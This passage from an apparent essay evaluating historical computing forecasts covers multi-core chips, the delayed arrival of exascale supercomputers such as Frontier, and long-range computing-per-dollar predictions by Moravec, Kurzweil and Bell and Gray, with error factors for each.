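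The grades are hard to read as a measure of forecasting skill. Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* ranks the commenters by average grade and lists the reasons. Some grades are for real forecasts, such as one that JavaScript would remain the main language for web pages. But one commenter got an A for explaining that in a certain device the electron gun is fixed and the beam moves. Another got a B+ for recommending a novel about Alzheimer's disease, and a third got a C for submitting an article without making any visible prediction. One commenter who found himself on the site said he had tried not to make predictions.

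The prompt also doesn't tell the model to consider how difficult a forecast was. Without a baseline, the model may reward obvious predictions, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. Several of the highest-ranked people have only three or four grades, so luck could account for much of their position. The model's input also included usernames, some of which belong to well-known experts, and their reputations may have influenced the grades.

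Hindsight is a subtler problem. The model was asked to look up the outcome before grading, so it could easily read a vague remark as a prediction of what later happened. It also chose whom to grade, even though it received every comment, so some selection remains.

A stricter version would have one model extract every statement that contains a quantity and a date, without looking up the outcome, and then have a program calculate the error factors. This would give the person who wrote "maybe 4 GHz" the same chance of being noticed as Rob. It would still miss the anonymous commenter who explained why 10 GHz would be so difficult but forecast no speed or date of his own.

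## Parallel computing: multi-core chips and the first exascale supercomputer

After heat stopped clock speeds from rising, designers still got more transistors with every manufacturing generation, and they used them to do more operations at once. One processor can start several instructions per clock cycle, one instruction can act on a whole row of numbers, and one chip can hold several processors, called cores. A supercomputer connects thousands of chips. Forecasters had to guess which kind of parallelism would dominate, how many cores a chip would have, and when the largest machines would reach 10^18 FLOP/s, known as exascale.

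### Why parallel hardware helps only some programs

Extra cores speed up only the work that programmers can divide. If that work takes a share p of a program's running time on one core, then n cores speed up the whole program by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. With p = 0.9, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast and 64 cores make it 8.8 times as fast. Adding more cores can never make it more than ten times as fast, because the tenth of the work that can't be split among cores takes as long as before. A faster clock had no such limit because it sped up the whole calculation.

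Scientists partly avoid the problem by giving a bigger machine a bigger job. If the spacing between points in a three-dimensional simulation shrinks by a factor of k, there are k³ times as many points. The simulation usually also needs k times as many time steps, so the work grows by a factor of k⁴. With a thousand times the work, k is about 5.6, and the simulation has about 178 times as many points and needs about 178 times the memory. Extra speed is therefore less useful if the supercomputer doesn't also have more memory.

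### Seven designs for a billion transistors

In September 1997 the magazine *Computer* published a special issue on what processors should do with a billion transistors. In *Billion-Transistor Architectures*, guest editors Burger and Goodman (1997) introduced seven competing designs. A year later, *A New Direction for Computer Architecture Research* (Kozyrakis and Patterson, 1998) graded most of them strong (+), neutral (0) or weak (−). The table shows some of the grades, with those for energy applying to portable devices.

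| Design | How it works | Desktop programs (integer) | Database servers | Ease of design | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide superscalar (two proposals) | One large processor starts many instructions per cycle, guessing ahead where necessary | + | 0 | − | − |
| Trace processor | Several cores work ahead on successive stretches of one program | + | 0 | 0 | − |
| Simultaneous multithreading | One large processor works on several tasks at once | + | + | − | − |
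| Chip multiprocessor | Four to 16 separate processors share a chip | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Raw | Software controls a large grid of very simple processors | 0 | − | + | − |

The seventh design combined a vector processor with main memory on the same chip.

The editors returned to the subject in *Billion-transistor architectures* (2004). None of the seven designs had become dominant. Manufacturers had emphasized clock speed more than the 1997 issue predicted, and power had become important in a way its contributors had not foreseen. The editors now expected most further gains to come from doing more things at once.

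The chip multiprocessor soon became the dominant design, under the name multi-core. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (Ghose, 2024) describes such chips as commonplace in computers of all sizes. Intel's six-core desktop chip of 2010, which had just over a billion transistors, fell within the 1997 forecast of four to 16 processors. Simultaneous multithreading also remained in use, as a feature of individual cores.

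The design's supporters were right partly for other reasons. Hammond, Nayfeh and Olukotun (1997), in *A Single-Chip Multiprocessor*, worried most about wires, which were getting slower relative to transistors, and next about the effort of designing and checking one enormous processor. Eight small processors keep most signals within a short distance, and engineers need to design only one of them. In the chips they compared, eight processors that could each start two instructions per cycle took up about as much area as one that could start twelve. They acknowledged that a program that can't be divided among the processors leaves most of the chip idle. Kozyrakis and Patterson rated the design lower for desktops for this reason.

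The 2004 verdict on power seems slightly too harsh. In 1997 Burger and Goodman wrote that minimising power and heat would be "paramount", and joked that the computer of 2010 could serve as a barbecue grill. Kozyrakis and Patterson expected a single pocket device to replace the phone, camera, pager and games console, and wanted its processor to use less than a watt. They marked down every design in their comparison on energy except the chip multiprocessor and Intel and Hewlett-Packard's IA-64. They said IA-64, which was used in the Itanium, was expected to dominate high-performance computing within a few years, but it never did. So people knew that power would matter, but they mostly missed that it would soon stop clock speeds from rising and leave manufacturers with little choice but to add cores.

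Burger and Goodman also quoted the 1994 American industry roadmap, which forecast that processors in 2010 would have 800 million transistors and clocks above 2 GHz. The transistor forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, measured against Intel's six-core chip. The clock-speed forecast was off by a factor of at most 1.9, measured against Intel's 3.9 GHz record, which is a growth-rate error of about 4 percentage points a year. The clock-speed forecast in the 2001 roadmap, published seven years closer to the date, was too high by a factor of three.

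### How many cores

The 2008 exascale study for DARPA, the US defence research agency, also projected core counts. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprints it in full. The study assumed that chips would stay the same size and that the number of cores would grow with transistor density, doubling about every three years. The next table compares the projection with the largest core counts on Intel and AMD server processors.

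| Year | Projected cores | Intel, one piece of silicon | Error factor | AMD, several pieces in a package | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.4 | 8 | 1.3 | 12 | 1.9 |
| 2015 | 20 | 18 | 0.89 | 16 | 0.79 |
| 2020 | 64 | 28 | 0.44 | 64 | 1.0 |

The projection for 2015 was good for both Intel's and AMD's chips. The projection for 2020 exactly matched AMD's 64-core package but was more than twice the core count of Intel's chip, which was a single piece of silicon. The group had assumed a single piece of constant size, so Intel's chip is closer to its reasoning, although customers could buy 64 cores in one socket.

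### The 2008 exascale study

DARPA wanted to know whether computing could become a thousand times more capable by 2015. The starting point was the petascale machine, which does 10^15 FLOP/s and first appeared in 2008 with Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The study group, led by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame, limited the future machine to 20 megawatts (MW) and 500 racks. The group measured speed with High Performance Linpack, which solves a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers and is the benchmark for the official supercomputer rankings.

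The power limit also limits the energy per operation. At one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, 10^18 operations per second take one megawatt, so 20 MW allows 20 picojoules per operation. That energy has to cover memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

The group tried three approaches. One continued the supercomputers of the time, built from the fastest commercial microprocessors. Limited to 20 MW, it would fall short of exascale in 2015 by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the energy needed to move data. Another used many slower, simpler processors packed closely together, as in IBM's Blue Gene machines. It came closer, but would not reach exascale until after 2020.

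For the third approach, the group designed a machine from scratch. Each chip had 742 simple cores, and each core had four arithmetic units running at 1.5 GHz. With 384 chips in a rack and 583 racks, the machine had 166 million cores and 664 million arithmetic units, enough for 10^18 FLOP/s. It needed 67.7 MW. The arithmetic units, with their registers and instruction memory, took about 20 picojoules per operation, or 20 MW in total, which was the entire power budget. Caches, main memory, leakage and moving data accounted for the other 48 MW.

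The 2015 date was therefore a goal, and the people who studied it did not forecast that anyone would meet it. Kogge (2009), in *Exascale Computing*, told a conference that ordinary progress would reach exascale "at best" around 2020, and with limited memory. The first official exascale score came in June 2022, from Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, two years after Kogge's best case and seven years after the goal.

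### How the official date moved

The US Department of Energy, which eventually paid for Frontier, set its own dates. In December 2009 it held a workshop on building exascale computers by 2018, described in its *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* gives the same date and the 20 MW power limit, and adds a price limit of $200 million. By 2011 the department was asking companies for a machine in 2019 or 2020. According to The Next Platform, a supercomputing news site, the department later moved the date to between 2023 and 2025 and relaxed the power limit to between 20 and 30 MW.

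| Date set in | Exascale expected in | Best official score by then, in 10^18 FLOP/s (also the error factor) | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 (DARPA) | 2015 | 0.034 | 7 years late |
| 2009 | 2018 | 0.14 | 4 years late |
| 2011 | 2019–2020 | 0.15–0.44 | 2–3 years late |
| About 2016 | 2023–2025 | 1.2–1.8 | 1–3 years early |

Each new date was closer to the actual one, partly because it was set less far in advance. Some outsiders were more sceptical than the officials. In 2011, when the goal was still 2018, the white paper *Exascale Research* correctly warned that exascale might be very hard to achieve "this decade".

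The 2018 date also happened to match the long-run trend. The fastest computer passed 10^9 FLOP/s in 1985, 10^12 in 1997 and 10^15 in 2008, so the thousandfold steps took twelve and eleven years. Borkar (2013), in *Exascale Computing*, showed the next step taking ten years, but it took fourteen. Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, likewise found that Frontier arrived four years later than the extrapolated curve implied, and dated the slowdown to 2013. In the official scores, the record rose 33-fold in the five years to June 2013, and the next 33-fold increase took nine years.

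The power limit explains much of the delay. Summit, which Oak Ridge installed in 2018, did 14.7 billion operations per joule, almost exactly what the study group had expected of its blank-sheet design. Kogge and Dally calculated that a Summit 6.7 times as large would have reached exascale that year, at about 67 MW. By this reckoning, the technology took three of the seven years to match the design's expected efficiency and the other four to reach exascale on about 20 MW.

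The government waited partly because of the cost. Oak Ridge National Laboratory put the electricity bill for a 600 MW machine at over $600 million a year, or about $1 million per megawatt. At that price, the enlarged Summit would have cost about $47 million a year more to run than a 20 MW machine, and buying it would have cost as much as 6.7 Summits. The government instead spent more than $300 million over eight years on research at six companies to make chips more efficient and reliable. Frontier met the power target almost exactly, but late. It did 52.2 billion operations per joule, so it needed just over 19 MW for each 10^18 FLOP/s.

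### Kogge and Dally's report card

Kogge had led the 2008 study and William Dally had done much of the work on the blank-sheet design, so in 2022 they were judging their own work, but they still listed many misses.

They were right that clock speeds would stay flat. The design ran at 1.5 GHz, and Frontier's main processors run at 2 GHz. They also expected very large chips with many simple cores, stacked memory chips, and a network that links groups of nodes through switches with many ports. (A node is a set of processors and memory that works as one computer.) Most importantly, they predicted that moving data would take more energy than calculating with it.

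The study group's largest forecasting error was a design that used only one kind of core. Summit and Frontier pair ordinary processors with graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. The group foresaw simple cores but gave each one too few arithmetic units. It also did not anticipate machine learning or the short number formats that suit it, which use less energy than 64-bit formats.

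Cooling proved easier than expected. The design used chips of about 215 watts and racks of at most 120 kilowatts. By 2022 manufacturers could cool 500-watt chips, and Frontier's water-cooled cabinets can draw up to 400 kilowatts. Frontier therefore fits into 74 cabinets instead of the design's 583 racks, although each cabinet takes up more than twice the floor space of a rack. It also needs far less networking equipment because it has fewer, larger nodes.

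Fears about reliability also proved wrong. Supercomputers regularly save their work so that they can restart after a fault. Researchers extrapolated from the failure rates of 2009 and feared that an exascale machine would break down before it had finished saving. Chip makers made their products more tolerant of faults, and fast storage inside Frontier's nodes cut the time needed to save from minutes to seconds. Failures became more frequent, as predicted, but they no longer stopped the work.

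The forecast that programs would need about a billion simultaneous operations was right, though its consequences were milder than many expected. Lucas, a member of the study group, asked in 2008 how many applications would run well with a billion threads. Under Amdahl's law, a program would leave half of such a machine's capacity unused if even one billionth of its work, measured by running time on a single processor, could not be done in parallel. According to Oak Ridge, the largest application at the time used about 100,000-way parallelism. Each of Frontier's roughly 38,000 GPUs handles between 1,000 and 10,000 parallel operations by itself, so programmers mainly have to divide their work among the GPUs, which is still difficult but much closer to what they already knew how to do.

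### Where Frontier fell short

DARPA had asked for a thousandfold gain in capability, not just in arithmetic. Frontier is more than a thousand times as fast as Roadrunner on the Linpack benchmark. But Kogge and Dally found that, relative to speed, memory had fallen more than tenfold since 2008, and the rate of data transfer to and from memory more than threefold. Total memory therefore grew about a hundredfold at most, which is too little even for the simulation that needs 178 times the memory to do a thousand times the work.

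Comparing Frontier with the original requirements shows more exactly how the forecasts turned out. Each of its 9,408 nodes has 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory and another 512 gigabytes of stacked memory attached to the GPUs.

| | Requirement | Frontier | Frontier / requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory to run Linpack (2008 study) | about 10 petabytes | 9.6 petabytes | 0.96 |
| Memory for as wide a range of problems as petascale machines (2008 study) | about 100 petabytes | 9.6 petabytes | 0.10 |
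| Memory, including non-volatile memory (Department of Energy, 2011) | 128 petabytes | 9.6 petabytes | 0.08 |
| Memory bandwidth (2008 study) | about 1,000 petabytes per second | 120 petabytes per second | 0.12 |

The bandwidth figure counts only the stacked memory, at its peak rate, but the ordinary memory would add less than 2 percent.

Bandwidth matters most for problems in which most of the numbers are zero, as in many simulations of physical systems. Kogge and Dally used a second benchmark, HPCG, to represent such problems. HPCG needs 8 to 10 bytes from memory for every operation. Frontier's memory can supply 120 petabytes per second, enough for only 12 to 15 petaFLOP/s, or little more than 1 percent of its Linpack speed. Its official HPCG score was about 14 petaFLOP/s. Kogge and Dally concluded that Frontier had met the exascale goal for programs dominated by arithmetic, but not for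 those limited by memory or bandwidth.

### AMD's forecasts from 2012

AMD, which made Frontier's processors, had started designing for exascale ten years earlier. *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* (Loh, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) compares those early plans with the finished machine.

A 2012 forecast put each node at 12 trillion FLOP/s. An exascale machine would then need at least 83,334 nodes, and probably more than 100,000, since no program keeps every node fully busy. A 20 MW power limit left at most 200 watts per node. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, an error factor of about 0.09 against the forecast of 100,000. Each node has a peak speed of 192 trillion FLOP/s, 16 times the forecast, and uses roughly 2,200 watts, 11 times the limit. Total power was still close to 20 MW because most of the difference in node count came from putting more hardware into each node.

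AMD's team had separated what it knew from what it was guessing. It knew that GPUs were moving into general computing and that the company was developing products with stacked memory, and Frontier uses both. The team guessed that future machines would supplement ordinary memory with non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, and would have processors inside the memory chips, optical links between nodes, and processor chips stacked on top of each other. Frontier's nodes used none of these. The team's only overly cautious guess was about the manufacturing process. It predicted the "10 nm" generation, but Frontier's GPUs use "6 nm".

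The team revised its design in 2014, 2016 and 2018, often to drop something that would not be ready. The 2014 version, for example, relied on stacks of sixteen memory chips, but the tallest on sale in 2023 still had eight. The 2014 revision also dropped non-volatile memory, partly because programmers were poor at guessing which of their data needed the faster memory. Some of the other ideas may have been early rather than wrong. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that ranked first in 2024, uses AMD chips that combine GPU and ordinary cores in one package, with processor chips stacked on a base layer.

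### The next thousandfold

El Capitan still led the official ranking in November 2025, with 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If the record had kept growing a thousandfold every ten or eleven years after 2018, the fastest machine of 2026 would reach 150 to 250 × 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly 80 to 140 times El Capitan's score. The ranking includes only machines whose owners submit results, and the companies with the largest AI clusters mostly don't. It therefore understates what the industry can build and mainly reflects what governments have been willing to buy for scientific work.

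On the old trend, supercomputers would reach zettascale (10^21 FLOP/s) in 2028 or 2029. Kogge and Dally considered 2036 and judged zettascale infeasible on the Linpack benchmark even then. They expected the energy of a 64-bit operation to fall from about 10 picojoules to 2 or 3, so the arithmetic alone would consume 2 to 3 gigawatts, more than a hundred times the power limit for exascale. Smaller transistors would not help much, because the wires between them are hardly shrinking.

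They thought a thousandfold gain on particular applications was more plausible, through specialised chips, shorter number formats and AI methods that replace part of a simulation. The Linpack record does not measure that kind of gain. To reach 10^21 by 2036, the record would have to grow by about 80 percent a year from El Capitan's score. It grew by 47 percent a year between 2013 and 2022, and by about 15 percent a year from then until late 2025.

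## Computing per dollar: forecasts over twenty years and more

A supercomputer's speed depends on its owner's budget as well as on the technology. People who forecast computing twenty years or more ahead have usually estimated how much computing a fixed sum would buy. Turn, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, did so in the 1970s, as did the roboticist Hans Moravec. Gordon Bell and Jim Gray, computer engineers at Microsoft, published a fifty-year forecast in 1997, and Kurzweil published his best-known forecast in 1999.

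### Measuring computing per dollar

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec charted how many million instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 would buy, using about 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, the earliest of them mechanical calculators. He found a thousandfold gain over hand calculation between 1900 and 1940, with a doubling every four years, and a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, with a doubling every two years. He estimated that the doubling time fell to eighteen months in the 1980s and about twelve months in the late 1990s.

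Such a chart needs a common unit of work, and no unit suits every machine. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, but at 1,000 for general work. Graphics cards are also hard to rate, because they do repetitive arithmetic far faster than they could run a word processor. They go faster still on short, imprecise numbers, which AI programs tolerate well.

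Forecasts of computing per dollar also depend on whether the dollar buys chips or complete computers. Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, estimated that chip density was growing by 60 percent a year, while the price of a complete computer fell by only about 20 percent a year because packaging and distribution didn't get cheaper as fast. At those rates, chip density would increase 110-fold over a decade, while the price of a complete computer would fall to about a ninth.

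Long comparisons also need to account for inflation. Based on US consumer prices, $1,000 in 1999 is equivalent to about $1,535 in 2019 and roughly $2,000 in 2026. Government statisticians also publish price indexes for computers alone, but these fall largely because computers improve, so adjusting for them would remove the trend being forecast.

### Turn's forecasts for the 1980s

In *Computers in the 1980s*, a forecast of hardware from 1975 to 1990, Turn (1974) projected the switching speed, power consumption, cost and size of logic circuits and used these projections to estimate how fast several kinds of computer would run. In *Computer Systems Technology Forecast*, Turn (1975) expected processors and memories in the computers of the 1980s to perform at least ten times better, with similar improvements in size, weight, reliability and cost. If performance rose tenfold and cost fell to a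 tenth, computing per dollar would rise a hundredfold.

Moravec's history of the computers in AI laboratories gives a rough way to check this. In the 1970s, researchers used machines of about 1 MIPS that cost around $1 million. The same speed cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, about $10,000 by the middle of the decade, and about $1,000 in 1990. The hundredfold gain had arrived by about 1985, and by 1990 it had grown to a thousandfold, or about 2,400-fold after adjusting for inflation since 1975.

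Turn's forecast was right, but "at least" ten times is a cautious lower bound. If he meant 1985, the error factor is about 1, and if he meant 1990, it is 10 or more. He was also right that competition in commercial markets drove most of the progress in integrated circuits. He wrote that the military market for rugged parts was much smaller.

### Moravec's computer to match the brain

To forecast when a computer could do as much processing as the human brain, Moravec started his 1998 estimate with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina appears to detect edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take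 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in the 2020s. He chose $1,000 because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what a person could do.

This was Moravec's fourth version of the forecast. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of Intel's new processors and reach 10^12 operations per second in about ten years. Nobody funded such a project, so the 1974 forecast is the only one of the four whose date can't be scored.

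| Forecast made | Speed and price | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 10^12 per second, in a supercomputer | Late 1990s | 1997 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 per second for $10,000 | 2020–2030 | By 2014 |
| 1998 | 10^14 per second for $1,000 | 2020s | 2022–2025 |

Moravec's mid-1980s forecast was too cautious by at least six years. In 2014 AMD sold a graphics card for $1,499 that did 11.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second. By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the price in his forecast tenfold. The new forecast therefore required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but he hardly changed the date, because prices had fallen faster in the 1990s and he assumed that they would keep doing so.

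The date when hardware reached the 1998 forecast's target depends on how instructions convert into FLOPs. Grace (2015), who studied trends in computing for the research group AI Impacts, used about 2.3 instructions per FLOP, which makes Moravec's target 43 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card passed that in 2022 at a list price of $1,599, when the forecast's budget of $1,000 in 1998 money was worth about $1,800. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the first consumer card to reach the target was the RTX 5090 in January 2025. The card alone cost $1,999, about the whole budget.

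Progress toward Moravec's forecast was less smooth than the final result suggests. He expected chips to exceed 100,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) within about ten years, but Intel's fastest four-core desktop chip of 2008 could start at most about 51,000 MIPS. In a later passage, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*, he put personal computers of 2008 about level with a 0.1-gram brain, 1/15,000 the weight of a human brain. In 2015 Grace estimated that a billion FLOP/s cost about $3, while Moravec's graph implied $1, an error factor of 0.33.

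The forecast has come true only if graphics cards count, because a sixteen-core desktop processor of the mid-2020s still runs at less than 1 percent of 100 million MIPS. Counting them seems fair even though they aren't general-purpose computers, since Moravec based his estimate on image processing, which graphics cards do well.

### Kurzweil's $1,000 computer of 2019

Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, estimated the brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a "personal neural computer" to reach that speed in 2012.

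In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil moved the date to 2019, but the book gives two prices for a device that matches the brain, both in 1999 dollars. The price is $1,000 in the timeline, as quoted in indi.ca's *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, and $4,000 in the main text, according to Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019). People remember the $1,000 figure. *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 review in The Christian Science Monitor, also used it, but with a date of 2020 to 2025.

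A buyer with $1,535 in 2019 could get Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti graphics card for $1,199 and build a very basic PC around it. In 2026 the equivalent $2,000 covers only the list price of an RTX 5090. The table compares Nvidia's peak speeds for both cards with Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16.

| Number format | 2080 Ti, trillion operations per second | Error factor for 2019 | 5090, trillion operations per second | Speed / forecast in 2026 |
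|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.44 | 0.00002 | 1.6 | 0.00008 |
| 32-bit | 14 | 0.0007 | 105 | 0.005 |
| 16-bit, matrix arithmetic only | 114 | 0.006 | 419 | 0.02 |
| 4-bit, matrix arithmetic only | 455 | 0.02 | 1,676 | 0.08 |

The forecast for 2019 was about 1,400 times too high at 32 bits and about 44 times too high at 4 bits. The growth-rate errors are −36 and −19 percentage points a year, respectively. Hardware still hasn't reached the forecast level in 2026, so the date error is at least seven years at any precision. Nvidia advertises twice the 4-bit speed shown here for the 5090, but only for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, and even that speed would be six times too slow. Many buyers also paid well over the list price.

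The low-precision figures are probably closer to what Kurzweil meant, because a signal between two neurons isn't a precise number. But they may be twice as high as they should be, because simulating one connection takes a multiplication and an addition, which Nvidia counts as two operations and Kurzweil appears to have counted as one calculation.

The $4,000 version of the forecast is equivalent to about $6,100 in 2019 dollars, roughly the price of a PC with four of the same cards. This improves the error factor fourfold, to 0.003 at 32 bits and 0.09 at 4 bits, which is not enough to make the forecast correct. Future and Cosmos also rejected the forecast, but it used an iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion FLOP/s as its comparison. The single graphics card was faster and cost about an eighth as much.

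Kurzweil later lowered the requirement. According to *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he used the semiconductor industry's projections to forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020. Nvidia's $699 RTX 3080, released in 2020, did 30 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and 476 trillion at 4 bits, so the error factors (actual speed divided by forecast) are 0.003 and 0.05.

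His forecast missed by so much because he assumed growth that was too fast. A $1,000 PC in 1999 did very roughly a billion operations per second. Reaching 2 × 10^16 in 2019 would have required speed to double every ten months, but the 32-bit speed doubled about every seventeen months. Assuming a doubling every eighteen months would have given a forecast of about 10 trillion operations per second, off by a factor of only 1.4.

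Kurzweil's 1992 article explains where such a fast rate could come from. He wrote that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every eighteen months, so a machine with many parallel elements would become four times as powerful in that time, which is a doubling every nine months. Clock speeds stalled in late 2004, which ended one of the two doublings he expected.

By 1999 Kurzweil also believed that the growth rate was increasing. Luu argues that this came from a poor curve fit. Kurzweil had plotted several points from the era of silicon chips and one much older point, then drawn what looks like a cubic curve through them. The old point pulls the left end of the curve down, so the right end has to bend upwards. Luu adds that semiconductor engineers of the time expected the fastest progress to be temporary, and that even undergraduate classes covered the approaching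 end of Dennard scaling. Luu may give the engineers too much credit, since Intel was forecasting clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz in 2001.

### Fast hardware and human-level AI

Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 was only about computing ability, and it was wrong because the hardware was too slow. It is often misread as a prediction that computers would be as intelligent as people by then. Indi.ca, for example, quotes it under the heading "Your computer will be as smart as you" and answers that a 2020 MacBook is not equal to a human brain.

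Kurzweil himself, at least sometimes, separated his claims about hardware from those about software. In 1992 he wrote that speed and memory would not automatically produce human-level intelligence, and that the machine's organisation and what it learned mattered at least as much. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he described the hardware claim as widely accepted and the software claim as more controversial.

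The brain estimate is a third claim, and it can be wrong even if the hardware forecast is right. Bell and Gray cited an estimate of 10^15 operations per second, which is between Moravec's and Kurzweil's. If computing per dollar doubles every eighteen months, the 200-fold gap between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates would put their dates eleven and a half years apart, even if they agreed about future hardware.

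### Bell and Gray's forecast for 2047

Bell and Gray forecast that computers would be 10 billion times as powerful in 2047 as in 1997 if processing, storage and networks kept improving by a factor of 1.6 a year. They considered it "safe to predict" at least a 100,000-fold gain. For the lower figure, they took a 450-fold increase in transistors per chip by 2010 from the 1994 industry roadmap and multiplied it by a further 225-fold increase over the next 37 years, which requires growth of only 16 percent a year.

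Bell and Gray's 450-fold increase was optimistic for processors. Intel's Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million transistors and its six-core chip of 2010 had 1.17 billion, a 156-fold increase and an error factor of 0.35. The same roadmap's forecast of 800 million transistors per processor was only a 107-fold increase, so their figure was probably for memory chips.

The memory forecast was less accurate. They repeated the roadmap's forecast that chips would hold 8 gigabytes in 2010, but the largest in mass production that year held half a gigabyte, an error factor of 0.06. They also expected a computer of 2010 to run 15 billion instructions per second. Each core of Intel's six-core chip could start at most about 13 billion per second, and all six together could start 80 billion, so the error factor is between 0.9 and 5.

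At the forecast growth rate of 1.6 times a year, computers in 2026 should be 830,000 times as powerful as in 1997. A PC with a 300 MHz Pentium II did about 300 million FLOP/s at its peak. A PC with an RTX 5090 does 105 trillion at 32 bits and costs roughly the same after inflation. That is a 350,000-fold gain, or 55 percent a year instead of the forecast 60, and the error factor is 0.42. At 4 bits, the gain is over five million-fold, well ahead of the forecast. For ordinary instructions on the main processor, the gain is less than a thousandfold, and the error factor is about 0.001.

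Bell and Gray's trend has nearly held for 29 years, but only for arithmetic that a graphics card can do in parallel. Consumer cards passed the "safe" 100,000-fold gain on that measure in 2020, 27 years early. For ordinary instructions, computers would still have to improve more than a hundredfold to reach it.

In one example, Bell and Gray expected that by about 2030 a computer would be able to draw *Toy Story* in real time, at 24 frames per second. Pixar's computers had taken seven hours to draw each frame at 165 MIPS, so the new machine would need to be about 605,000 times as fast, or 100 trillion operations per second. The RTX 5090 reached that speed in 2025. Bell and Gray's own growth rate, applied to the 1994 machines that Pixar used, gives 2022 rather than 2030.

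They also expected better algorithms to improve image drawing as quickly as better hardware did, which would bring the date forward to 2010. But no home computer of 2010 could draw film-quality images in real time at the 20 million pixels per frame they had specified.

### Were hardware forecasts conservative and software forecasts optimistic?

Bell and Gray wrote that Bell's hardware forecasts had usually been conservative and his software forecasts optimistic. In 1975, when he headed research and development at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment, Bell forecast that a shared computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which then cost a million dollars, would sell for $8,000 in 1997. They called this accurate, though by 1997 an ordinary PC costing around $2,000 had more memory. They wrote that his mistake was not foreseeing how far mass production would lower prices.

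His example for software was speech recognition. In 1960 he thought useful progress would take twenty years, and it took nearly twice as long. A panel of experts for the US Navy was even more hopeful in 1969 and expected voice input or output in common use by 1978. Bell and Gray were again too optimistic in 1997, when they assumed that speech would work in every device with electronics by 2010, including watches, toys and household appliances.

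The rule works less well for hardware in general. The chapter that proposes the rule includes an exception. In 1962, Marvin Camras forecast that a small memory pack would hold 10^20 bits within fifty years. The largest hard drives in 2012 held about 3 × 10^13 bits, about three million times less. Kurzweil's forecasts were also far too high, as were Intel's clock speed forecasts from 2000 to 2002.

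The date of the forecast seems to matter more than whether it was about hardware. Bell's prices from 1975, Moravec's forecast from the mid-1980s, Intel's clock speeds from 1989 and Coffee's from 1995 were all too low. Many of the forecasts made between 1999 and 2002 were too high. Bell and Gray were writing near the end of a long period in which hardware had repeatedly done better than expected, and correcting for that by forecasting even faster growth would have been risky. However, the pattern partly reflects which forecasts survived, and Moravec's 1998 forecast doesn't fit it.

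Software forecasts can also be too cautious. Bell and Gray thought it unlikely that a computer could pass for a person in a video conversation within fifty years, a forecast that already looks doubtful in 2026. Their worst judgement about large machines was that scientists would keep using specialised vector supercomputers because clusters of separate computers would communicate too slowly, but Frontier is such a cluster.

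### Why graders disagree about futurists

Published grades for futurists range from almost perfect to almost zero. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil assessed 108 of his own predictions for 2009 and marked 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", a total of 94 percent. Luu gives him 7 percent on the list of predictions behind the popular claim that he is 86 percent accurate. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteer graders judged 12 percent of his predictions for 2019 true, 12 percent weakly true and 52 percent false.

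Holden Karnofsky (2022), who writes about forecasting and the long-term future, was more positive about futurists in general. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* examined the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, which kept him from picking authors whose predictions he already knew to be good or bad. One reader objected that famous authors might still be unusually accurate, since stories with a ridiculous future are less likely to become classics.

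Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, all of whom did poorly. Michio Kaku, a physicist, scored 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Luu then added people he remembered as good forecasters, which he acknowledged could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 percent and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent. Caplan mostly bet against other people's bad predictions, so his perfect score shows how much a score depends on the choice of questions. Luu and Karnofsky graded different people on different predictions, so their results don't really contradict each other.

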